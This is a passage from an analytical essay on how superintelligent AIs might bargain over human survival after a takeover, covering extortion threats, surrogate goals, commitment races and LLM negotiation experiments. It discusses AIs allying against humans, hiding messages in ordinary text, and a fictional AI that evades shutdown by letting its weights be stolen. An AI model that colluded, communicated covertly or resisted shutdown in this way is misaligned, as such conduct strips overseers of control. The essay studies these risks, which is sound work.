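| Value of torment (death = 0, good life = 1) | Break-even chance that B carries out the threat |
|---|---|
| −1 | 50% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −99 | 1% |
| −999 | 0.1% |

B carries out a threat only if it makes one, A refuses, and B follows through. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 25% and 10%, *r* is 0.5% and humans still come out ahead. If the chance that B follows through is 20%, they only break even. A threat of death could not leave humans worse off than they would be among indifferent AIs that were going to kill them anyway. But if those AIs would have spared them for some other reason, such as the hope of selling them to aliens, A's concern could expose them to a new danger.

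Once B has made a threat, A and humans have different interests, because yielding would take galaxies from A and nothing from humans. Suppose B demands 10 million galaxies and A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will torment people if A refuses. With *m* at 20 million galaxies, refusing is as bad for A, on average, as losing 8 million galaxies, so A refuses. That takes humans from 1 to an average of −39 on the scale above. They would want A to yield, although before the threat they might have wanted A to have a reputation for refusing.

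### Refusing on principle

A reputation for refusing can protect humans. If B knows that A will never give in, B has no reason to threaten it, because B would expect either to lose *t* by carrying out the threat or to lose credibility by backing down. A therefore has to adopt a policy of refusing, and convince B of it, before B commits to a threat. The policy also has to cover threateners who really would go ahead, because if A gave in whenever B was determined enough, B would have a reason to become that determined.

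Harming humans would use so few of B's resources that A's policy of not yielding has to be almost perfectly convincing to deter B. In the torment example, B gains 5 × 10⁻⁴ of all resources if A yields and loses about 10⁻¹² if it carries out the threat. The threat is therefore worth making if B thinks the chance that A will yield is more than about one in 500 million.

Guards on Earth would do a lot to deter such threats. If B had to use a ten-thousandth of all resources (two million galaxies) to reach the people there, it would make the threat only if it thought A had at least an 18% chance of yielding. But B might already hold humans or scans of their brains, and then guards would be useless.

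A policy of refusing threats is also dangerous if A mistakes an offer to trade for a threat. Suppose B really would lose 20 galaxies by sparing people and asks A for 30 in return. A takes this for extortion and refuses, so B goes ahead with its original plan and everyone dies, although A would have given as many as 20,000 galaxies to save them.

Yudkowsky has suggested a softer rule for dealing with someone who has a different idea of fairness. If Bob thinks that he and Alice should split $100 evenly and she insists on $60, he accepts with a probability just below five sixths. Alice then expects slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by asking for more, but they still usually reach a deal. Suppose A uses this rule when buying human survival from B. An even split of the surplus would give B a profit of 9,990 galaxies, but B asks for 15,000 galaxies, which would give it a profit of 14,980.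 A should then accept just under two thirds of the time. B gains nothing by asking for more, but about one time in three A refuses and humans die. A and B might find that risk acceptable as a way to discourage greed, since both care much more about galaxies than about human survival.

### A rule that ignores the torturer's tools

A and B could also agree on a way of settling disputes that rewards neither for being able to hurt the other. The most developed proposal of this kind is the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction), which comes from informal mathematical work published online.

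It is easiest to understand when only B has a choice and A can only give B galaxies in return. B gets exactly what it could have had by acting only in its own interest, and A gets the rest of the best joint outcome. The table lists B's options in the running example. Values are in galaxies, and A's concern for humans is converted into the number of galaxies A would give up for their sake.

| B's option | Change for B | Change for A |
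|---|---|---|
| Leave Earth alone | 0 | 0 |
| Use Earth and kill everyone | +20 | −20,000 |
| Torment humans | −0.02 | −20 million |

Under Nash's threat model, B commits to tormenting humans and A gives it 10 million galaxies. If torment were impossible, B would commit to killing everyone and A would give it 10,010 galaxies. Under the ROSE value, A gives B 20 galaxies either way, because B's best option for itself is to use Earth, which is worth 20 galaxies to it. If B had no use for Earth, A would give it nothing.

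A simpler rule would be to assume that B does whatever is best for itself if the talks fail, and to split the surplus evenly. But a trivial change in B's interests could then greatly change how much A gives B. If clearing Earth were slightly inconvenient for B, A would give it nothing. If clearing Earth gained B a single star, A would give it about 10,000 galaxies. B would therefore have a strong reason to find some tiny use for the planet. Under the ROSE value, B would get only what that use was worth to it.

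When only B acts, this is provably the only rule that meets five conditions: nobody gets less than they could guarantee alone, nothing is wasted, duplicate options make no difference, B never loses by having more options, and adding a free way to destroy the other's gains changes nothing. When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages two cases, one with each party moving first. The first mover gives the other just enough to secure its cooperation, assuming the other would otherwise serve its own interests rather than make threats. The second mover then offers to do whatever is best for both together and keeps what this adds.

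The condition about the button covers only harm that is equally bad for the victim whatever the victim does. B might find an action that ruins all of A's options except giving in. Under the ROSE value, B gets something for that, but how much depends on what B gains by winning, not on how badly it can hurt A. If both parties became very good at finding such actions, the result would approach a coin toss over which of them gets its favourite outcome.

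B would also have to accept the rule. An AI that could get 10 million galaxies through Nash's kind of threat has no obvious reason to settle for 20, and nobody has shown that rational agents would arrive at the ROSE value by themselves. The rule might be more useful as a standard that developers train AIs to follow, since B would then have no reason to build the means of torturing people.

### Giving the threat another target

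A *surrogate goal* changes what B does if A refuses, but doesn't reduce what B can demand. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent add a meaningless goal to its existing ones as a "honeypot" for anyone who wants to threaten it.

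*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her buying the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her the same to carry out and be just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she goes ahead, Bob's business is unharmed.

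A could do the same for humans by caring as much about B burning some of its own fuel as it does about B tormenting people. B would still get its galaxies if A yielded, so it has no reason to object. If A refused and B carried out the threat, B would waste some fuel and humans would live as before. If the surrogate goal diverts nine out of ten threats from people to fuel, and torment counts as −99, humans could tolerate a 10% chance that B carries out its threat, instead of 1%.

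The surrogate goal works only if it is credible. Otherwise, B would expect A not to care when the fuel burned, and would go on threatening people. The two threats must also be equally burdensome for B. Even then, B would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. A could give B a reason by being slightly less willing to yield when B threatens humans, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this makes things worse if the threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. B would then threaten people as before, and A would be more likely to refuse. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides will often not know exactly how attractive each possible threat is, which makes it hard to choose a good substitute.

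Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could have surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent firm demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often but ignore pointless ones, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

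Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked much less well than training it on examples or dividing the task into three steps, each with its own prompt. In the three-step method, the model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model that knows no real harm will follow may be less inclined to give in. Training and the three-step method matched the model's responses to ordinary threats about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects on other behaviour.

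The trained model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and it could only give in or refuse. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the experimenters had to instruct them not to. A superintelligence would presumably understand the idea much better, but B would also be much better than a fraudulent directory firm at telling whether A's new goal was real.

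### Improving the outcome whatever happens

Surrogate goals are one example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the parties' strategies that leaves every party at least as well off no matter how the original strategies would have played out. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for people who leave a negotiation to representatives whose behavior they cannot even estimate. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties whose representatives would go to war over a territory. The parties can instead tell them to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both sides then avoid the destruction without losing any bargaining power.

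DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who have estimates of what the others will do, and who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains a default strategy and a rule for renegotiating. The programs first compute what would happen if both followed their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful and both rules lead to the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

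In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get nothing. Assistants that renegotiate could detect the clash and move to the third slot. Each can still demand its favourite slot and get it if the other gives way, so being willing to renegotiate does not reduce what it can get.

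They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will want a program that renegotiates. Each will also be willing to accept any improvement up to the point at which it gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each side, which the third slot provides. They also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general, because players may still fail to agree on anything better.

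A and B could attach such a rule to their main negotiation. If their demands turned out to be incompatible, they would move to an outcome that both preferred to B tormenting anyone, such as B burning some fuel. A would avoid a loss of *m*, and B would avoid whatever it would lose by carrying out the torment.

However, the guarantee protects A's payoff, and A is willing to trade human lives for galaxies. In the running example, A would be just as satisfied with humans dead and an extra 20,000 galaxies as with humans alive. Either outcome could give A its guaranteed payoff, so the rule has to mention humans to keep them safe.

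The proofs also assume that the programs can read each other's code exactly and that each player is certain nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If A suspected that B would see this willingness as weakness and raise its demands, A might do better by being unwilling to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible, because a program that renegotiates acts exactly as its default would toward anyone who doesn't.

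### Committing too early

Most of these remedies work only if A adopts them before B commits to its threat. If B learns before committing that A will never pay, B does better to make no threat. But if A first learns that B will torment people unless it gets 10 million galaxies, A may do better to pay. Each AI therefore gains by committing early, but it may then not know what the other has done. If A commits to refusing and B commits to its threat before either hears from the other, B has to torment people and gets no galaxies in return.

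Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls this problem a commitment race. He worries that AIs might make some of their most important commitments while they still understand very little, because taking time to think would let a rival commit first.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, each AI can, before bargaining begins, commit itself to limits on how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. Bargaining begins once each knows the complete procedure the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, as when one has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, each does whatever it had decided to do if the talks failed, which may include fighting.

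The model doesn't assume that the AIs are in a Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. In an equilibrium, A would not plan to refuse a threat that B was certain to carry out. But before the AIs see each other's commitments, each may be confidently wrong about the other, so even two very intelligent AIs could end up in a conflict that neither expected.

Closing a communication channel can help or harm a bargainer. Suppose A wants to make a sophisticated commitment but needs time to work out how. If B can reach A before then, B may rush to lock in a high demand, hoping that A will adapt to it. A can remove that incentive by refusing to listen. But B might reason the same way, and then neither would hear about the other's commitment until it was too late.

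The AIs could reduce the danger by making their commitments conditional. One might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on half. They could also make penalties gradual. A commenter on the model imagined two sides that each want 51% of a resource and destroy part of the other's share when they don't get it. With suitable rules, each ends up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the resource instead of fighting over all of it. At that rate, A and B would still lose 1.2 billion galaxies, but humans would be unharmed as long as the penalties fell only on galaxies.

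Surrogate goals and rules for renegotiating are safer to adopt early than demands are, because they leave the other side no worse off and so give it no reason to hurry into commitments of its own. A could commit to them first and decide later how much to demand. However, it would have to consider humans when making those early commitments, while it had a universe to bargain over and only a millionth of its concern was for them.

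## Races and conflict before an agreement

The bargains described so far take place before either AI has harmed Earth. A and B might instead start expanding while they are still negotiating. Whichever slowed down would then fall behind, and the month's delay that makes up most of *c* could become a far greater loss than an AI that cares only slightly about humans would accept.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

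This is why Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason humans would die after a takeover. An AI at war with an equal might grab resources that people depend on, and he thought the by-products of rapid industry were a much bigger danger to people than an AI blocking out the Sun. If all the AIs delayed by a couple of days, their combined resources would hardly change, but an AI that delayed alone could lose a large share to its rivals.

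He gave no figures for the loss, but a simple growth model gives an idea of its size. Suppose A and B have equal industries that double in every period *T*, and that they eventually divide the universe in proportion to their industries. If A stops growing for a time *d* and B does not, A's share becomes

1/(1 + 2^(*d*/*T*)).

If industry doubles every year and A pauses for a month to keep Earth habitable, its share falls from 50% to about 48.6%, a loss of 289 million galaxies. If industry doubles every month, B becomes twice as large as A during the pause, and A's share falls to one third.

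If both pause, they keep equal shares and together lose less than a billionth of all resources, or 20 galaxies. Even with yearly doubling, A therefore loses at least 14 million times as much by pausing alone as the two would lose by pausing together. Almost all of what A loses goes to B, so the AIs as a group lose very little.

If A's caring is satiable and it values resources at a constant rate, it will pause alone only if *k* exceeds the share it would lose by pausing. The table also gives the longest time A would pause if *k* were one in a million.

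| Industry doubles every | A's share after pausing alone for a month | *k* must exceed | Longest lone pause if *k* is a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 48.6% | 1.4% | 3 minutes |
| three months | 44.2% | 5.8% | 45 seconds |
| month | 33.3% | 16.7% | 15 seconds |
| week | 4.7% | 45.3% | 3.5 seconds |

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts anything above a thousandth as a large motivation to keep humans alive. Even in the slowest of these races, A would need more than ten times that to justify pausing. A weaker A would lose less by pausing, but still too much for a *k* of one in a million to justify. If it starts with 1% of all industry and industry doubles yearly, it loses about 0.056% of the universe by pausing for a month, which is over 500 times that *k*.

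Faster growth is not always worse for humans, because the share A loses depends on how many doublings it misses. A one-day delay when industry doubles daily sets A back by one doubling, the same as a one-month delay when industry doubles monthly. Christiano guessed that if AI developed as fast as Soares and his colleagues expect, keeping Earth liveable would delay it by hours or days instead of a month.

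The table also assumes that A's pause would save people, which is true if A controls Earth and B is building somewhere else. If both are building on Earth, B will boil the oceans whether or not A stops. Greenblatt points out that a fast industrial expansion needs only some of the AIs to want it, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. If A could do neither, it would gain nothing by pausing.

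A might build shelters instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that shelters for everyone would take a tenth of A's industry at the start of the race. Building them then would reduce A's share to 47.4%, a far bigger loss than it would accept. After 15 doublings, the same shelters would take only three millionths of its industry, and an A with a *k* of one in a million would build them. But human industry now runs on roughly 20 terawatts, and after about 13 doublings it would use as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. If the growth happened on Earth, people would be dead before A was willing to shelter them, though A might become willing in time if most of the growth happened in space.

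### How long a race would last

Soares, who expects an early winner, attributed his disagreement with Christiano to their different views on how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. Others commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* also disagreed about this. One expected AIs to take a little over three years to go from doing a fifth of AI research to doing all of it, and then about six months to approach the limits of what computers can do. He thought several competing groups might well exist at that point, though he would not put the chance above 80%. Another thought AI would face shortages of energy, cooling, capital and raw materials, and that no amount of intelligence could overcome all of them in hours or days.

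A month's delay can decide a short contest. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, two American companies are only one month behind the leader at the start of 2027. If a one-month lead were enough for total victory, a leader that paused for a month would lose its whole advantage, and a contestant level with its rival that did the same might go from a 50% chance of winning to almost none.

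However, A may not need to pause in a short contest, because there is less time to ruin Earth. If A wins, it can protect people using a billionth of what it owns. If the two sides are equally matched, humans would then have about a 50% chance of survival, minus the chance that the fighting kills them. In a long race where neither AI pauses, humans could die whichever side was ahead. So humans may be better off if Soares is right about decisive advantages, as long as A has a good chance of gaining one.

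The growth model also assumes that a share of industry becomes an equal share of the universe, which may be wrong in either direction. A and B would launch their probes from the same solar system, so if all the probes travelled at the same speed and A launched a month late, B would reach every galaxy first. Defenders have perhaps an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, according to one commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk about whether good values can survive competition. If they do have it, and B has enough probes, A could lose every galaxy it hoped to claim. But a journey to a distant galaxy might take five billion years, and a probe faster by one part in sixty billion would make up the month. A might therefore lose nothing if it kept improving its designs while its factories stood idle. It would have to decide whether to pause without knowing which case applied.

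### Keeping a truce

A joint pause would solve most of this, and A could easily compensate B for the 20 galaxies. But B would gain far more by secretly carrying on. If industry doubles yearly and A stops for a month, B gains 289 million galaxies by cheating, whereas A would give at most 20,000 for human survival. If the pause is a separate deal and B loses only A's compensation by breaking it, A would have to catch B within about three minutes to make cheating unprofitable.

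A can do much better by making the pause part of the main treaty. Suppose that treaty prevents a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, and that B's half of the saving is two billion galaxies. If the whole treaty collapses when B cheats, then with yearly doubling B would lose more than it could gain from a month of cheating. With monthly doubling, a month of cheating would bring B 3.3 billion galaxies, so A would have to catch it within about 18 days. That should be possible for an AI watching a rival's factories in the same solar system, though perhaps not if B could hide them.

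The same problem would arise if B cared about humans as much as A does. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race that kills everyone. But with a *k* of one in a million, each would do better to keep building whether or not the other paused, so the race could kill humans even though both AIs wanted them to live.

### Whether competition removes slight caring

In a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre described how a longer race might affect slight caring about humans. AIs would build new AIs, which would build others in turn. Some would care a little more about humans than others, and some would be more careful about what they built. Those best at seizing resources, and at building successors that were also good at it, would become more common. After many generations, the AIs would have whatever values had been most useful in the early competition, and Tyre saw no reason for these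 to include concern for humans.

Slight caring can therefore save people only if some of the early AIs care and the AIs learn to coordinate before many generations have passed. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate, since racing until they have wasted much of the universe seems stupid. He was unsure how much selection would happen before they did.

Greenblatt replied that an AI does not have to value power for its own sake to compete well. Any patient, far-sighted AI can see that it needs power to get what it wants, so it can do exactly what a power-hungry rival would do and act on its real values once it is secure. Competition would then not select against those values. Tyre agreed that far-sightedness can make up for uncompetitive values, but expected the earliest AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people are. Early competition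 would then mostly favor AIs with competitive values, and later competition would favor AIs that plan well, so slight caring about humans would be most at risk at the start.

A perfectly far-sighted AI could wait a billion years to make paperclips, but to keep living people alive it would have to act before its industry, or its rival's, killed them. Greenblatt acknowledged this in the same exchange, writing that if competition were extreme and the AIs could not coordinate, people might need huge shelters to survive the boiling of the oceans, and an AI that cared one part in a million might be unable to provide them. He was fairly optimistic that the AIs would reach an agreement before then.

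Another participant objected that competition would have little effect on such a small preference, which Christiano had also argued. The arithmetic supports this if the AI spends only a millionth of its growth on humans. It would take a million doublings to fall to half the size of a rival that spends nothing on them. If every reachable star were as bright as the Sun, today's industry could double only about 115 times before it used all their light. The caring AI would by then be less than a hundredth of a percent behind.

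The same participant suggested that coordination might even leave less kindness in the world, because uncoordinated AIs would keep small leftover preferences that nobody had bothered to remove. Someone replied that an AI might remove them on purpose. If it decided that only winning mattered and adopted a personality to match, it could drop its concern for humans at once, without generations of selection.

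The objection from size is much weaker when an AI has to protect humans during the race, because what it gives up then depends little on how small its preference is. Suppose that half of a large population of AIs care about humans enough to pause for a month, and that industry doubles monthly. After one pause, the caring AIs have a third of all industry, after two they have a fifth, and after three they have a ninth. AIs that care only one part in a million would not pause, so they would keep up with the rest and still have their preference at the end of the race, but the humans would be dead.

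Human history offers some evidence that competition does not destroy everything people value. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values are not arbitrary but came from the fierce competition for resources in which humans and every other species evolved. If competition produced kindness once, it might do so again. In an online exchange on the same question, one participant thought that cooperation might be a common result of competition but added that it need not include humans. Another suggested that humans had learned to cooperate with others of similar power. Humans would be far less powerful than superintelligences, and Carlsmith listed the need to protect frail biological humans as one way good values might be a handicap in competition.

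### When the agreement comes

What A can get for humans depends on when the AIs stop racing. If they agree before they expand, A can ask for a joint pause and an intact Earth. A *k* of one in a million is then a thousand times what A needs.

If A and B agree only after industry has ruined the climate, the most A can get for the survivors is shelter or a digital existence. A may also be willing to give up less for them. Suppose A would give up 20,000 galaxies for all eight billion people, and its concern is spread evenly among them. If only eight million are left, it would give up 20. That might still be enough, because a small refuge takes fewer resources than a planet, and B has little to gain by killing anyone once most of its expansion is over.

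After the last human has died, the AIs can bargain only over records, such as the brain scans that Soares thought an AI might sell to aliens. If neither AI had made any scans, no later treaty could bring anyone back. A might also buy scans, but only if it regarded a revived copy as the person who had died, or cared about the copy for its own sake. If B expected A to give 10,000 galaxies for the scans, B would have a good reason to make them before its industry killed people. But B would have to know about A's concern early enough, and scanning everyone would use equipment that B wanted for the race.

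A would accept terms worse by up to 20,000 galaxies to reach an agreement while humans were still alive. One percent of the universe is 200 million galaxies, so this concern would hardly speed up talks in which the AIs were a few percentage points apart. B could stall to exploit A's concern, but would gain at most 20,000 galaxies by doing so. The AIs would settle when it suited their other interests, and humans would live if that was soon enough.

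### Whether AIs would agree early

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that powerful parties tend to side with each other because they can communicate better with each other than with anyone weaker. In its example, a tribe tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but their representatives meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. Both nations soon learn of the plot, and each can offer the other a better deal than the tribe can, so they conspire against the tribe. Superintelligences would have a much greater advantage over humans. They might hide messages in ordinary text, and as their reasoning improved, they might reason more alike and so predict each other more easily.

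The first reply to that essay predicts a different alliance. AIs that partly share human interests would ally around those interests, and the rest would form an opposing bloc, much as the Allies and the Axis did. A would presumably join the first group. But two hostile blocs might race harder than two AIs whose only quarrel was over their different goals.

AIs that allied against humans could agree on how to divide territory and still strip it as fast as they can. An agreement on the pace of expansion, or on which places to leave alone, would save people. A would have a better chance of getting such an agreement in time if the AIs had already worked together to take power, because they would have ways to talk and to check on each other.

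In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, two AIs that care nothing for humans become partners within weeks. Agent-4 expects its American developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese AI, then called Deep-1, decides to cooperate with it. The two form something like a merged company of several hundred thousand copies, spread through every part of the Chinese developer's work so that neither can easily betray the other. Both have strong reasons to act quickly, because Agent-4 needs computers and an ally, and Deep-1 gains a great deal from Agent-4's technical knowledge. Neither has any reason to include humans.

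The two AIs' later deal with Elara-3 takes longer, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's story doubted that it would work as described. To get good terms, Agent-4 and Deep-2 (as Deep-1 is by then called) have to show Elara-3 that they are as powerful as they claim, but doing so could expose the weapons of mass destruction they are secretly making. Real AIs in a race might face the same difficulty, since anything one revealed to prove its strength could help its rival prepare. The balance of power would also keep shifting, and an AI that expected to be further ahead next month would have a reason to delay signing.

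In the comments on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a reader asked what it would mean for an AI to own anything once it had outgrown companies and laws. A reply said that an AI controls resources once it has enough military power to keep others away from them, and that in the story a jointly built AI enforces the final division with a robotic police force. If AIs need armies before they can make lasting agreements about property, some of the industrial growth that threatens people will come before any such agreement.

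In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith was optimistic about races that everyone taking part would rather avoid because of the waste, since better technology may make promises easier to trust. He was more worried about what he called locusts, agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no further purpose for them. A paperclip maximiser can agree to slow down because it wants resources left for paperclips, but a locust loses what it values by slowing down. If B were a locust, a month's pause might be as bad for it as for the very impatient B, which would have wanted about eight million galaxies in return, and A would give only 20,000. Carlsmith saw some pressure towards becoming a locust, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may have an advantage over one that wants it for something else.

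One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* saw no reason why AIs should coordinate more easily than humans do, since the difficulty comes from the structure of the game and not the stupidity of the players. The commenter who had put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80% thought these groups would very probably join forces to disempower humans. He also imagined that they would fight among themselves and eventually negotiate a peaceful settlement. Whether they settled in the first month or the tenth year would make little difference to A and B, but if their industry doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years.

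## Experimental evidence and published estimates

No experiment has tested the whole situation, in which at least two AIs divide something valuable and one of them gives a little weight to bystanders who would lose everything under some of the possible deals. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly with language models that are far from superintelligent and sometimes with people.

### Language models dividing money

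In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. In experiments, people offer slightly more than 40% on average, and an even split is the most common offer.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave the game to six language models, five of them small enough to run on a laptop. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000. Each model played for itself in some rounds and advised a person in others, against either a human or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination 50 times.

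| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Offers varied widely around these averages. With $10 to divide, the larger Llama model offered about 92% to another AI when it played for itself, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Mistral told one person to keep $1 and give away $9. The models' stated reason for generous offers was usually the risk of refusal. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be polite and helpful made them too generous, but warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at its offer.

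Generosity of this kind is poor evidence that a model would care about humans as A does, because the recipient could refuse the offer, unlike the humans in the case of A and B. It may also fade as more is at stake, since four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. The smaller Llama's offers fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase, from 83% of $10 to 44% of $10,000. That trend would reach zero at about $20 million, far below the stakes between A and B, but the extrapolation is unreliable, especially as Gemma became more generous with larger sums and GPT-5 mini barely changed.

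GPT-5 mini played close to the textbook strategy. A later experiment with a newer model gives little support for the hope that more capable models will do the same, and that bargaining theory will therefore fit superintelligences better than it fits people.

### Bargaining when delay is costly

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points, some with each other and some with GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final offer. Each stage of delay reduced the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second's by 60%.

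Working backwards gives the offer that purely selfish players would agree on. The first player could keep nearly everything at the last stage, which is worth 36 points after two delays. At the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, which are worth 36 after one delay, and keep 40, which would be worth 16. So an opening offer of 16 should be enough for the second player to accept.

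GPT-5.4 opened with 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. When it refused an offer, its counteroffer would have left it about 42 points on average, worth about 17 after the delay. In 40 of 41 cases, the counteroffer would have left it worse off than the offer it had refused. People behave like this too, and economists usually attribute it to a sense of fairness. Whatever the cause in GPT-5.4, it was not maximising its points, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI that does maximise what it wants would bargain.

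The effect of patience is hard to test with language models because they lose nothing by waiting. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment on supply contracts, the experimenters tell each agent how quickly both sides discount the future. They distinguish this stated rate from the real patience of the firm the agent works for, since two models can exchange offers in seconds while the firm waits days for approvals. Such an experiment can show whether a model can use a stated discount rate, but not whether an AI that really wanted its galaxies sooner would make concessions to get them.

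In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), language models also bargain as a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit, as B would if it didn't know how much A cared. They have to find out by talking whether a deal is possible. In some scenarios the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so they shouldn't make a deal. A model trained only to reach agreements would do badly there, just as A would if it gave B more for human survival than it thought human survival was worth.

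### Acting for somebody else

An AI can reach an agreement without serving the person it represents. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests 17 models that negotiate for a user who has set limits on what the model may agree to or reveal. The models represented the user faithfully in 6% to 75% of cases, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based program. Roughly half of the 13,755 agreements the models reached fell short of faithful representation.

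Many models also revealed a private fact or limit in 2% to 56% of cases when the other side invented a pretext for asking. If A revealed its own limit, it would get a worse deal, but humans might be safer because B would no longer risk asking for too much. A superintelligence would presumably be better at keeping secrets, so this weakness in current models is unlikely to determine how much humans receive.

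Few of these experiments include threats. The tests of surrogate goals by Oesterheld and colleagues do, in scenarios that vary the tone of the bargaining and how openly the threat is made. In one scenario, the chief of operations at Miami airport negotiates landing fees with an airline. The threats in these tests target the person or business that the model is helping, whereas B would threaten people who have no part in the negotiation.

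### Deals that affect a bystander

The last version of the Osaka experiment came closer to this. Fu and colleagues gave each participant a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned against somebody else, so a person who refused an AI's offer could reduce a stranger's pay. People accepted 86.0% of the AI's offers of less than half when its earnings went to nobody, and 97.6% when they might go to another participant.

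A would likewise accept a worse deal if humans were going to die when the talks failed. However, each version of the experiment had only 26 participants, who had to work out from the payment rule that a stranger might benefit. Their concern also had little effect on their offers, which averaged 38.3 points with a possible beneficiary and 38.2 without one.

In *Sharing with the powerless third* (Schwaninger 2022), pairs of people negotiated freely over money for themselves and for a third person who had no say. The bargainers cared more about fairness to each other than to the third person. A bargainer gave the third person something only if the other bargainer would give the same amount, even when the two had shown very different levels of generosity on their own. In earlier ultimatum games with a passive third player, neither proposers nor responders seemed to care much about that player.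 Responders did not even seem to mind how much the third player would get if they refused the offer, which is hard to reconcile with the result from Osaka.

If A bargained like Schwaninger's participants, it would insist that B match its contribution to humans. B would give up nothing, so A would give up nothing either, and humans would die even if A's *k* were a thousand times what protection requires. An AI without this sense of fairness would have no reason to insist on matching, but A might have learned it from human writing, along with its concern for people.

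AIs can also profit at a bystander's expense. Araujo and Uhlig cite Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), who show language models colluding. When sellers collude, their customers pay more and have no say in the arrangement. This resembles a deal between two Bs. An experiment closer to the case of A and B would give one seller a slight concern for the customers and vary how much it had to give up to protect them.

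### When several misaligned AIs are as good as an aligned one

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that several AIs with the wrong goals can serve a person almost as well as one with the right goals, which might seem to offer humans much more. In the paper's example, a doctor consults AIs made by different drug companies. Each AI wants patients to get better but also favours its maker's drugs. Each drug has only one maker, so when a prescription changes, one company gains what another loses. The biases therefore cancel out when the AIs' goals are averaged, leaving the doctor's goal.

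In general, a person called Alice has to choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *y*. Each AI has its own utility function *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*). The theorem requires weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant *d* such that

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*, *y*) + *d*

is within ε of Alice's utility for every action and every state. No single AI has to want anything close to what she wants.

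Each AI commits to a way of conversing. Alice sees these commitments, questions the AIs, and takes the action that looks best to her. If a perfectly aligned AI could have told her enough to find her best action, then in every Nash equilibrium among the AIs, her expected utility is at most 2ε lower than that AI would have achieved for her.

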